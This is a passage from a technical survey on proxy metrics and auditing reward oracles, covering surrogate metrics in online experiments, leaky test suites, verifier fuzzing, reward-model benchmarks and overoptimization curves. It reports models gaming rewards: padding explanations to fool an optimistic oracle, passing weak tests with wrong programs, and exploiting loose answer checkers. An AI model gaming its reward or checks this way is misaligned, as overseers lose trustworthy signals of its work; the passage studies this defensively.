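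Tripuraneni and colleagues used 307 experiments on a recommendation system to build a weighted combination of three metrics. The combination did better than any of the three alone, but its estimated quality was only 0.30. Under their statistical model, if effects average zero, a proxy of that quality has the same sign as the true long-term effect about 60% of the time. The errors should occur mostly on changes with small effects, where they do the least harm.

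### Luck that moves both metrics

Estimating $\rho$ is hard because random assignment sometimes puts slightly more enthusiastic users in the group that gets the change. Those users click more and stay longer, so both metrics appear to respond even if the change did nothing. Sigerson and colleagues note that if you randomly reshuffle which users count as treated, these sham experiments still show a strong relationship between the two metrics.

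In a simulated example from Tripuraneni and colleagues, the true effects have a correlation of 0.2, while the estimation errors have a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects. The correlation between the estimated effects is then $(0.2 + 2 \times 0.7)/3 = 0.53$. The example is exaggerated, but in their real experiments the errors in many metrics had a correlation of around 0.6 with the errors in the long-term outcome.

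The size of each experiment determines how much the errors distort the result. The formula in Bibaut and colleagues is

$$\text{observed covariance} = \text{covariance of true effects} + \frac{4}{n}\,(\text{covariance among users}),$$

where $n$ is the number of users in each experiment. Return to the shop, and suppose that its changes are a hundredth as large as before, since real effects tend to be small:

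| Users per experiment | Correlation between estimated effects |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | +0.72 |
| 100,000 | +0.26 |
| 1 million | −0.41 |
| 10 million | −0.58 |

With small experiments, the shop mostly measures the correlation of 0.8 among its visitors again. Running more small experiments doesn't help, because each one has the same bias. At Netflix, Bibaut and colleagues cut 96 real comparisons down to different numbers of users. The slope relating the long-term metric to the short-term one was about 50% steeper with one million users per experiment than with 15 million.

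Since a company knows the covariance among its users accurately, it can subtract the second term. For the Netflix data, this reduced the typical bias by about 63%. The company can also split each experiment's users at random and estimate the effect on the proxy from one half and the effect on the goal from the other, so that the errors in the two estimates are independent.

However, a less biased estimate doesn't always lead to a better choice of proxy. Provenzano gives an example with two candidates. The true effects of A have a covariance of 1.0 with the goal, and shared errors add another 1.0. For B, the figures are 0.8 and 0.4. The observed covariances differ by 0.8, but subtracting the shared errors shrinks the difference to 0.2. The uncertainty from the limited number of experiments stays the same, so the company needs 16 times as many experiments to rank the two as reliably.

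Provenzano simulated this problem using data on 69 candidate proxies from 262 experiments at the fashion retailer Zalando. A method that left the shared errors in ranked 82% of pairs correctly, while two methods that subtracted them in full ranked 73% and 64% correctly. Leaving the errors in works only if metrics that move together among customers also tend to move together across experiments. They did at Zalando, but for a metric like the shop's clicks, this approach would favour a harmful proxy.

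Another approach is to judge a proxy by the decisions it leads to. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) adds up the long-term effects of launching every past change that appeared to raise the proxy. The decision and its long-term effect have to be measured on different users, or a lucky assignment of users will inflate both. When Provenzano measured both on the same customers, the apparent benefit of the uncorrected method rose from 0.249 to 0.562.

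### How often short-term gains reverse

The experts at the workshop thought that changes rarely have opposite effects in the short and long run. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which the launch decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. They add that systematic public evidence is scarce, because long experiments are expensive and companies reserve them for unusual changes.

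The exceptions often involve the quality of content. When Facebook removed several quality checks from its ranking for a random group of users, including one against clickbait, most measures of activity were higher after a month, but after two years the group was less active than other users. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but was above the comparison group's by three months.

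Learning the relationship without experiments is less reliable. A 21-month experiment varied the number of adverts on Pandora, a music service. Researchers compared the measured effects with estimates from a range of observational methods, and found that the estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

### Engagement and what users say they want

All these studies use some form of later behaviour as the goal, but people may keep using a service they don't much value. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared engagement with what users said they wanted.

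In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each person: the first ten that the platform's algorithm would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying or lingering on a tweet. Participants saw both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to be shown others like it.

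Twitter's randomised experiments had already shown that its algorithm makes people spend more time on the platform than a chronological feed does. Milli and colleagues found that users rated the tweets the algorithm chose only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological feed. They rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological feed. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations.

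This was a preregistered audit, not a randomised field experiment. It compared what two rankings selected at one moment, so it can't show how months of either feed would affect people. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

What users say they want is also a proxy. Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each person from the tweets that person had rated highest. This feed contained less anger and less hostility between political groups, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side. Almost all of the reduction in hostility came from showing fewer attacks on the reader's own side.

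*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found a larger mismatch among young adults choosing news. The feeds they built themselves had less in common with an engagement-maximising feed than randomly ordered feeds did.

### Changes that no past experiment tried

A correlation across experiments is better evidence than one across users, but it depends on which changes people chose to test. If the shop's past experiments had shifted interest as much as they shifted exaggeration, the correlation between their true effects on clicks and purchases would be +0.6. This would be a correct estimate from real interventions, and clicks would look like a reasonable target.

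Suppose an optimiser now receives a reward of 0.1 per click and has the same cost of effort as in Baker's model. If interest and exaggeration are equally costly to change, clicks rise by 2 and purchases by 0.3. If exaggeration costs a tenth as much, perhaps because a program can rewrite every title overnight, clicks rise by 5.6 and purchases fall by 0.6. Each action still has the same effects, but the optimiser uses a different mixture of them.

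The size of the changes also matters. Bibaut and colleagues allow for a curved relationship between proxy and goal by assuming that effects are small, which is often reasonable for digital experiments. Their estimate then describes the slope near the current state. For example, if moving the proxy by $s$ changes the goal by $s - \tfrac12s^2$, experiments that move the proxy by 0.05 will show the goal rising by almost as much, but moving the proxy by 3 would lower the goal by 1.5.

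Past experiments contain little information about large changes. Sigerson and colleagues point out that teams usually end ordinary experiments early if the effects are very large, so those that run long tend to have modest effects. Teams are especially likely to end experiments early when a change is clearly harmful, which leaves less long-term evidence about harm than about benefit.

Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that each new experiment comes from the same population as the past ones. They call this a strong assumption, though they found no significant evidence against it in their own data. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) likewise requires the new users, the new treatment and its effects on the short-term metric to resemble the earlier ones. These conditions are plausible while product teams keep making the same kinds of change for the same reasons, but much less plausible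 once the teams start looking for whatever raises the proxy most, or have a program do it.

One participant at the workshop described how this can happen. Suppose past experiments show that changes which bring more people back on day 7 also bring more people back on day 60. A team targeting day-7 visits could send everyone a notification every seven days. Day-7 visits would rise, but the team could not use the past experiments to predict day-60 visits, because none of those experiments had raised day-7 visits in that way.

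## Auditing an oracle before anything is optimised against it

An auditor can look for faults in an oracle without the expense of a long training run, using only the oracle, some outputs and a more trustworthy judgement of those outputs. The attack rates and the tail audit described in earlier sections are two ways to do this. Other checks are meant to predict what kind of failure training will cause, or which tasks it will affect. All of these checks need the outside judgement because the oracle gives the same reward to a right answer and to a wrong one it accepts. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, the more of these accepted wrong outputs an audit covered at the start, the less often the trained policy produced them.

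### A task with a computable true reward

To test whether an audit predicts the result of training, researchers need a task where they can compute the true reward of every output. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) builds one from access-control policies, which are ordered lists of rules for allowing or blocking requests, such as an AI agent's request to send an email. Each request has ten features, including the user's role, how the user logged in and whether the message contains credentials. These combine into 124,416 possible requests, few enough for a program to compute a policy's decision on every one.

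The model in training sees a request, the policy and the decision, and writes a few sentences explaining the decision. A program then checks which features the explanation cites. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values settles the decision, whatever the other features are. It is a minimal sufficient reason if removing any feature would stop it being sufficient. Precision $P$ is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason. Recall $R$ is the largest share of any one such reason that the explanation cites. Apart from penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision, the true reward is

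$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Arunkumar and colleagues then degraded this exact oracle in seven ways that resemble common shortcuts, such as checking only the decision or using a language model as the checker. They audited each degraded oracle and trained a model against it, using the exact oracle to record the true reward of every output.

### Selection error and the sign of the gap

The audit computes the oracle's selection error and its signed gap. Selection error is the probability that the oracle scores the worse of two outputs higher when their true rewards differ. A tie in the oracle's scores counts as half an error. The signed gap is the oracle's average score minus the average true reward. The oracle is optimistic if the gap is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

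Suppose the only minimal sufficient reason a policy blocks a request is that the user has not logged in and the message contains credentials. Five explanations state the decision correctly but cite different features. The table shows their scores under three simple oracles. One checks only recall, one checks only the decision, and one gives half the true reward.

| Features cited | True reward | Recall only | Decision only | Half marks |
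|---|---|---|---|---|
| both relevant ones | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| one relevant | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| one relevant, one irrelevant | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| all ten | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| one irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| **Selection error** | | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| **Signed gap** | | +0.10 | +0.50 | −0.25 |

The five explanations make ten pairs. The recall oracle ranks two of them wrongly, because it scores the explanation that cites everything above the second and third explanations. It also ties on two pairs, and counting each tie as half an error, its selection error is 3 in 10. The decision oracle ties on every pair. The half-marks oracle's scores are almost all at the wrong level, but it ranks all ten pairs correctly, so best-of-N would make the same choices with it as with the true reward.

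The selection error and the gap both depend on which outputs the auditor includes. Without the explanation that cites all ten features, the recall oracle's selection error drops to 0.08 and its gap becomes −0.04. The oracle then looks nearly harmless and slightly pessimistic, because only that explanation exposes its weakness.

For each of 60 requests, Arunkumar and colleagues therefore wrote six kinds of explanation, called probes: a faithful one, one with half the reason, one that cites every feature, one that gives only the decision, one with the wrong decision, and one that cites only irrelevant features. Because templates generated the text, they knew exactly which features each probe cited and needed no model to write it.

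### What the audit predicted

Arunkumar and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for 150 steps against each oracle. They measured the model's true reward on 96 explanations for policies not used in training. This reward was 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two results, they come from separate runs.

| What the oracle does | Selection error | Signed gap | True reward after training |
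|---|---|---|---|
| gives the exact reward | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| confuses related features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| has a language model find the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |
| misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
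| misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| checks only recall | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| checks only whether the cited features are sufficient | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| checks only the decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |

Oracles with a selection error below 0.1 did little or no harm. With the two optimistic oracles whose selection error was about 0.2, the model learned to pad its explanations with features that didn't matter. In the first run with the sufficiency oracle, the oracle's average score reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Citing every feature always gives a sufficient set, so the oracle could not penalise padding. One explanation late in training cited eight features when only three mattered, and scored 1.00 with the oracle but 0.55 with the exact reward. The explanations did not get longer, so a check on length would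 have missed the problem.

The oracle that checks only the decision failed for a different reason, which is that nearly every explanation stated the decision correctly. All the outputs in a group therefore usually got the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. Selection error alone doesn't reveal this problem, so one also has to sample some groups from the model and count how often all the rewards in a group are identical.

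The pessimistic, noisy oracles made learning worse without teaching any particular trick, and their scores were below the true reward. An operator would probably notice something was wrong at a score of 0.5, but a score of 0.94 looks like success.

At the start of training, the language-model judge gave the model's explanations an average score of 0.884, against a true average of 0.731, so the researchers informally expected the model to exploit it. That expectation was wrong, which made the judge a useful test, and its low selection error was the better guide. But the audit had also classed the judge as pessimistic, when it was optimistic about the outputs the model actually wrote. Here too, the sign of the gap depended on which outputs were chosen.

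A plain error rate can mislead, as Egashira and colleagues also found. With the missing-rule oracle, deleting a single rule from one policy changes the decision on 10.1% of all requests but leads to a selection error of only 0.042, because the oracle still ranks most explanations correctly.

### How much damage to expect

Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the results with a formula,

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\,s\,u,$$

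where damage is the true reward lost compared with training on the exact reward, $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of steps on which rewards within the group differ. The fitted $\beta$ is 1.81 for optimistic oracles and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, $s = 0.209$ and $u = 0.547$, so the formula gives 0.207, compared with an actual loss of 0.204. For the decision-only oracle it gives 0.07, less than half of the actual 0.158.

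They conclude that a pessimistic oracle is safer than an optimistic one. That advice goes somewhat beyond their results. The pessimistic oracle that misread 15% of features had a selection error of 0.192 and led to losses of 0.193 and 0.223 in its two runs, about the same as the optimistic oracles with similar selection errors. The optimistic ones have a larger $\beta$ because they led to these losses in half to two thirds as many effective steps. For a training run of fixed length, the clearer advantage of the pessimistic oracle is that the failure is visible in its score.

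The formula was also fitted to existing results. The researchers ran the audit behind it after the first set of training runs, then tested it by repeating the experiment with different software, two models and several training settings. The same types of failure recurred. The sufficiency oracle did damage in all ten repeat runs, by more than twice the standard error in seven of them. But the damage was smaller, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs, and the fitted values of $\beta$ fell to 0.57 and 0.18. Tests specified in advance ruled out the number of trainable parameters, numerical precision and longer training as explanations. Starting from a better model did turn one negligible effect into a clear one, perhaps because a model has to be fairly competent before it can exploit the oracle.

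In one repeat run, optimising against the decision-only oracle led to a loss of 0.094, as large as the loss with the sufficiency oracle. A model that gets almost no signal can still drift, so a saturated reward isn't safe. The audit seems useful for predicting the kind of failure, but it can't predict how large the loss will be. These experiments all used the same kind of task, and the largest model had four billion parameters.

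Even the exact reward had a coverage problem. When the researchers tested the trained models on real public policies, the model that had learned to pad still cited nearly everything, yet it had the highest average $F_1$, 0.779. The differences between models were within the margin of error, but $F_1$ clearly did not expose the padding on these policies.

### Finding the tests that pay for wrong programs

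Few tasks come with an exact reward, but programmers can often get a second, larger set of tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) audited the Python problems of MBPP using MBPP+, an extended version that adds about 105 tests per task to the original three. Zhang fixed the main hypotheses and criteria before collecting the data they applied to.

The audit draws 16 programs for each task from the model before reinforcement learning and runs both sets of tests. A task's leakiness is

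$$\frac{\text{programs that pass the original tests but fail the extra ones}}{\text{programs that pass the original tests}}.$$

If ten of the 16 programs pass the original tests and four of those ten fail the extra ones, the leakiness is 0.4. If no program passes the original tests, the leakiness is undefined.

Zhang then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks for 400 steps, in five runs rewarded by the original tests and five rewarded by the extra ones, with everything else the same. In the runs with the original tests, leakiness predicted the tasks on which programs would be wrongly rewarded. Across 216 tasks, its rank correlation with the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 0.80, and 0.79 after controlling for task difficulty. On the 77 tasks flagged in the audit, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

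Two other small models gave correlations of 0.81 and 0.70. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 tasks would have removed about half of the leak.

### Exposure and damage

Yet the wrongly given reward hardly affected what the models learned. Models trained with the extra tests solved 0.20 percentage points more of the 292 new tasks than models trained with the original tests (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). On the training tasks, the original tests gave a reward 8.37 points higher than the extra tests did.

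The audit measures exposure, which is how much reward goes to wrong outputs. Damage is how much worse the trained policy is than it would have been with a better oracle. Exposure leads to damage only if the reward changes the policy for the worse, and there was little sign of that in these runs. About 15% of rewarded programs were false acceptances throughout training. The characteristic mistakes were about as common among accepted programs before training as after. On the task with the largest persistent leak, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different, so training was not converging on one trick. Li and colleagues call this pattern inheritance.

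The 0.20 figure should be read against the small gains from training, which raised the share of tasks solved by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+. The models therefore had little improvement to lose. Zhang's criterion for a harmless leak allowed a loss of up to 1.5 points, more than half of the MBPP gain. The upper limit on the loss in the data was lower, at 0.75 points, but this is still about a third of the average improvement.

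The audit also could not predict which new tasks would have worse results. For the first model, performance on new tasks with leaky tests improved by 1.6 points less under the original tests than under the extra ones. For the second model, it improved more under the original tests.

Zhang limits the conclusion to models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short programs. In runs of 800 steps with the two other models, the share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow, although for one of them the test would probably have missed a rise of four points. The wrong programs were also ordinary errors, not attempts to exploit the tests. A larger model that can recognise test inputs could exploit the same weakness, and the original audit would not detect this if the untrained model never did it.

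### Sixteen samples and imperfect extra tests

Sixteen programs are also too few to find every ordinary leak. If 10% of a task's passing programs are wrong and ten programs pass, there is a 35% chance that all ten are right and the task looks clean. The programs written during training later exposed leaks in 74 tasks that the audit had marked as clean. The audit was weakest on hard tasks, where sometimes only one of the 16 programs passed the original tests.

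The extra tests also had faults. Zhang examined all 2,821 recorded false acceptances for the first model and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong programs, with an interval from 36% to 61%. Others were correct programs that a faulty test rejected, or failures caused by invalid inputs, differing conventions or time limits. The estimate fell from 68.8% as Zhang identified more of these cases. Leakiness therefore measures disagreement between two sets of tests, and someone still has to check which set is at fault.

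Where no second set of tests exists, a stronger model could read the programs instead. In an exploratory follow-up, DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked a correct program above a falsely accepted one about 90% of the time when the small models had written them, but only 62% of the time when it had written them itself. Another model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, did no better on DeepSeek's programs, so it seems that a strong model's errors are harder to spot, whichever model is judging. This makes the method less reliable for auditing the training of the strongest models.

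### Generating wrong answers on purpose

Sampling finds only the mistakes that a model already makes. Software engineers use fuzzing, generating many awkward inputs to see whether a program mishandles them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to verifiers.

The method starts from a task with a known answer and alters outputs so that it is known whether each one is right. For the question 7 × 8, the output "56 looks tempting, but the final answer is 54" is wrong, but a checker that takes the first number as the answer will pass it. Ray ran every output through a stricter checker and a loose one with deliberate bugs. An output that only the loose checker accepts points to a specific line of code to fix.

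Ray did this for mathematical answers, tool calls (structured requests that a model sends to another program) and short Python functions. The table gives the share of wrong outputs each checker accepted and the repair that removed the most false acceptances.

| Outputs | Loose checker | Strict checker | Most useful repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| mathematical answers | 83% | 0% | require a marked final answer |
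| tool calls | 87% | 0% | check the values of the arguments |
| Python functions | 56% | 0% | ignore printed text and check what the function returns |

These rates are a poor guide to how often a real checker errs, because Ray wrote the bugs and chose alterations that would trigger them. The zeros also apply only to the generated cases. The sequence of repairs is more informative. Requiring a marked final answer cut false acceptances in mathematics from 83% to 23%. Adding a check for contradictory answers made no further difference, and comparing numbers more strictly removed the rest.

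To see whether an optimiser would find the bugs, Ray ran a simple search over answer templates. With the loose mathematics checker as the reward, the average reward reached 0.967, while the strict checker accepted only 15% of the answers. With the strict checker as the reward, both figures were 0.762. In a separate test, two queries to the loose checker were enough to find an exploit in 94 of 100 trials. But the templates already contained many exploits. A language model would have to produce them itself, and Ray did not train one.

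### What strictness costs

Ray also tested existing open-source checkers on 60 wrong and 40 right mathematical answers. Coverage here means the share of outputs that a checker can read.

| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 10 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 90% |
| a stricter checker built on SymPy | 0 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 76% |

SymPy is a program for symbolic algebra. The stricter checker avoided false acceptances partly by reading fewer formats. It still accepted all 40 correct answers here, but it could reject correct answers from a model that formats them differently.

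In all ten of math-verify's false acceptances, the answer gave the correct value in a sentence but lacked the final-answer marker that Ray's rules require. These acceptances are errors only if the criterion includes the marker, and a teacher grading the same answers might well accept them. An auditor therefore has to decide what the task requires before treating a disagreement between two checkers as a bug.

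An oracle can also have a low acceptance rate because it cannot read its inputs. A third tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls because it could not read any of them. A fuzzing report therefore needs to include coverage, and results on some right answers as well as wrong ones.

### Does a reward model's accuracy predict the trained policy?

Reward models are the usual oracle when there are no tests or answer key. Developers train them on people's choices between answers, then measure their accuracy on a fixed set of similar choices. The most direct way to evaluate a reward model is to train a policy against it, but Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call doing this for every reward model prohibitively expensive. They ran one such experiment, with members of the public judging the trained models, to find out which of 12 cheaper metrics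 best predicted the result.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured the link in a simulation. They made ten reward models from the same base model by corrupting different shares of the training labels. Each one in turn played the part of the true reward, with the other nine as cheap oracles. For each pair they computed how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved,

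$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^{*}) - J(\pi_0)},$$

where $J$ is the average true reward, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $\pi$ the policy optimised against the cheap oracle and $\pi^{*}$ the policy optimised directly against the true reward. If these score 2, 5 and 6, the policy has achieved 75% of the possible gain.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The study's Kendall correlations imply that the more accurate of two reward models led to the better result about 83% of the time with best-of-N and 73% with PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different policies.

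The choice of test answers mattered too. Accuracy was most informative for best-of-N when the test compared middling answers with poor ones, and for PPO, which moves the policy further, when it compared very good answers with middling ones. Collecting five answers per question instead of two raised the correlation for PPO only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67.

### When the reward model comes from another family

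*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test of 1,865 questions. On most of them, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, scores on the test correlated at 0.87 with the models' average performance at choosing the best of 16 answers to questions from other benchmarks.

The score was much less useful for training. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same policy with PPO. Very low scores indicated worse results, but suitable reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies, so the ranking would be little help in choosing among them. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy had started from different base models, and some of the top scorers hardly improved the policy.

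The correlations in Wen and colleagues' simulation may be too favourable for someone who downloads a reward model. Their reward models and policy all came from Llama-3-8B, so the mismatch between base models that Malik and colleagues found could not arise. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of using the finished reward model.

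### A perfect ranking that teaches slowly

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Suppose one oracle scores three answers 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and another scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Both rank the answers perfectly, so best-of-N would pick the same answer with either. But training also depends on how far each reward is above the average, and with the second oracle this difference is tiny.

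*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this by the variance of the rewards an oracle gives to the policy's own outputs. It proves a lower limit on the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount. Other things being equal, this limit is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance. The first oracle's variance is about 1,200 times the second's, so the limit is about 11 times higher for the second.

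One experiment compared six reward models. One of them ranked every pair correctly, but its scores fell within a narrow range. All six scored on a common scale, so the comparison did not depend on arbitrary units. The table gives each measure's correlation with the rise in true reward after one pass through the training questions.

| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| accuracy on the policy's own outputs | −0.28 |
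| accuracy on outputs from other models | −0.51 |
| reward variance | 0.83 |
| average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative figures result in large part from the deliberately compressed reward model and rest on only six points, so they don't show that accuracy is harmful in general. Variance also indicates only how fast a policy learns. With longer training, policies trained on imperfect reward models stopped improving sooner, and some began to get worse. In another experiment, a publicly available reward model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match.

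The variance of a reward model's scores depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor one for another. A universal ranking of reward models can't reflect this. The audit takes little work, though, because measuring variance requires only some outputs from the policy and their scores, without any labels.

### Later results

More recent studies also find that a reward model's accuracy on benchmarks is a weak guide to how well it works in training. In *R-Align* (2026), two language-model judges with similar scores on three benchmarks were each used to train the same initial policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on independent tests while the other collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a reward model with a better benchmark score did not always produce a better chatbot, and that its susceptibility to reward hacking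 mattered more. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the score by making answers longer, whereas answer length was much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

Benchmarks of personal preferences seem to predict even less. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three of them, and the best had rank correlations of only 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results. These values are consistent with a ranking of six reward models, which would be too few to distinguish such correlations from zero.

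These results may be weak partly because accuracy counts all errors equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that departures from the true reward are not always harmful, because different errors affect training differently. The planted errors in arithmetic also differed in their effects.

### Choosing an audit

The audits differ in what they ask of the person running them.

| Audit | Labels needed | Cost | What it can miss |
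|---|---|---|---|
| selection error and gap on written probes | the true reward of each probe | low once someone has written the probes; no model needed | weaknesses that no probe represents; the size of the damage |
| leakiness from 16 samples | a second, stronger set of tests | 16 programs per task, each run on both sets | mistakes the untrained model rarely makes; whether exposure becomes damage |
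| fuzzing | none by hand, but a rule for which altered outputs are right | runs on an ordinary computer | bugs outside the list of alterations; disputes about the criterion |
| reward-model benchmark | a correct choice for every question | expensive to build, cheap to reuse | a poor match with the policy; small differences in score; errors on outputs that only training produces |

For a reward model, it makes sense to run the label-free variance check alongside the benchmark, and to test accuracy on answers from the policy that will be trained. For a program that checks code or mathematics, fuzzing and sampling can each catch some flaws that the other misses. Fuzzing can include outputs that no current model would write, but somebody has to think of them. Sampling can uncover flaws that nobody thought of, though only those that the model's outputs already trigger.

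A flaw that is unforeseen and initially rare can escape both checks. The word "python" was such a flaw in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, because an auditor without inside knowledge would have had no reason to include it in a test of arithmetic.

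## Trial optimisation, and what no test of the oracle can show

A pilot lets the optimiser search for flaws that a static audit misses. Engineers optimise against the oracle under test, and a trusted oracle marks a sample of the results at each stage. If the optimiser finds a flaw that nobody foresaw, the tested oracle's score keeps rising while the trusted oracle's marks level off or fall.

### Running a pilot

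A simple pilot has five steps:

1. Choose a series of levels of optimisation pressure, such as a checkpoint every 25 training steps, or best-of-N with N doubling from 1 to 256.
2. Set aside a few hundred questions that play no part in training.
3. At each level, collect answers to these questions and record the oracle's average score.
4. Have the trusted oracle mark a random sample of the same answers without seeing the scores.
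5. Plot both averages against the pressure. Stop when the trusted average has failed to improve for a number of levels agreed in advance, and keep the policy from the best level.

With 300 answers marked right or wrong, the trusted average has a standard error of up to 2.9 percentage points, so a pilot of this size can easily miss a decline of two or three points.

Best-of-N pilots need fewer marks, because one pool of marked candidates gives a result for every N up to the size of the pool. Sort the $M$ candidates by the oracle's score, lowest first. In a random subset of N, candidate $i$ has the highest score with probability

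$$w_i = \binom{i-1}{N-1}\Big/\binom{M}{N},$$

because the other $N-1$ members must all come from the $i-1$ candidates below it. Suppose five candidates, from the lowest score to the highest, are wrong, wrong, right, right and wrong. Adding up the weights of the right ones gives the trusted curve:

| N | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the chosen answer is right | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

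The rubric experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues show the two curves in real training. With the weak medical judge, the training reward peaked at about step 475, at or near the end of the run, but the panel's marks peaked at step 250. The HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score kept nearly all of its gain.

Stopping late did little harm by the panel's measure. Across three policy sizes, the checkpoint with the highest training reward scored between 0.45% and 1.81% below the panel's best mark. Watching the second curve would have saved a lot of computing in these runs but improved quality only slightly.

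### Curves for reward models

The best-known formulas for these curves come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by three researchers at OpenAI. Having people label enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised against the small models and recorded the scores the large model gave to the results.

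They measured pressure by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. If $R$ is the gain in true score, the curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. In the best-of-N formula, $\alpha$ is the gain per unit of distance at the start, and $\beta$ is the rate at which this gain shrinks. In the reinforcement-learning formula, $\alpha$ is the gain at $d = 1$. That formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right for the very first steps.

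The study links the coefficients to two of Manheim and Garrabrant's routes. The small model's own score rises roughly in proportion to $d$. $\alpha$ is smaller than that slope, and the gap reflects regressional error, which comes from selecting outputs that score well by chance. The study attributes most of $\beta$ to the extremal route, where the policy reaches outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they stayed reliable under more optimisation. In reinforcement learning, the size of the reward model hardly affected $\alpha$.

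The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and returns to zero at twice that distance. The distance $d$ is related to the number of candidates $N$ by $d^2 = \log N - (N-1)/N$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the true score is highest at about 150 candidates, and the gain disappears at about 24 million. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

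Reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain. A low-compute best-of-N pilot therefore can't be used to determine how much KL divergence is safe in training. The two methods were more similar in how the true score changed with the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher true score before that score declined.

The curves are also averages over many questions. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 chose "A sponge", with a true score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose an answer about a tornado, whose proxy score was far higher but whose true score was −0.34. Best-of-30,000 chose one about potholes, with a true score of 0.55.

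### Beyond the end of the pilot

A fitted curve is most useful if it also predicts what happens under more pressure than the pilot applied. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports one such prediction. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to 1,000 candidates, then ran an experiment with up to 60,000, and the formula held. This is good evidence, but the extrapolation was fairly short, because the formula depends on $d$, which rose only from 2.4 to 3.2.

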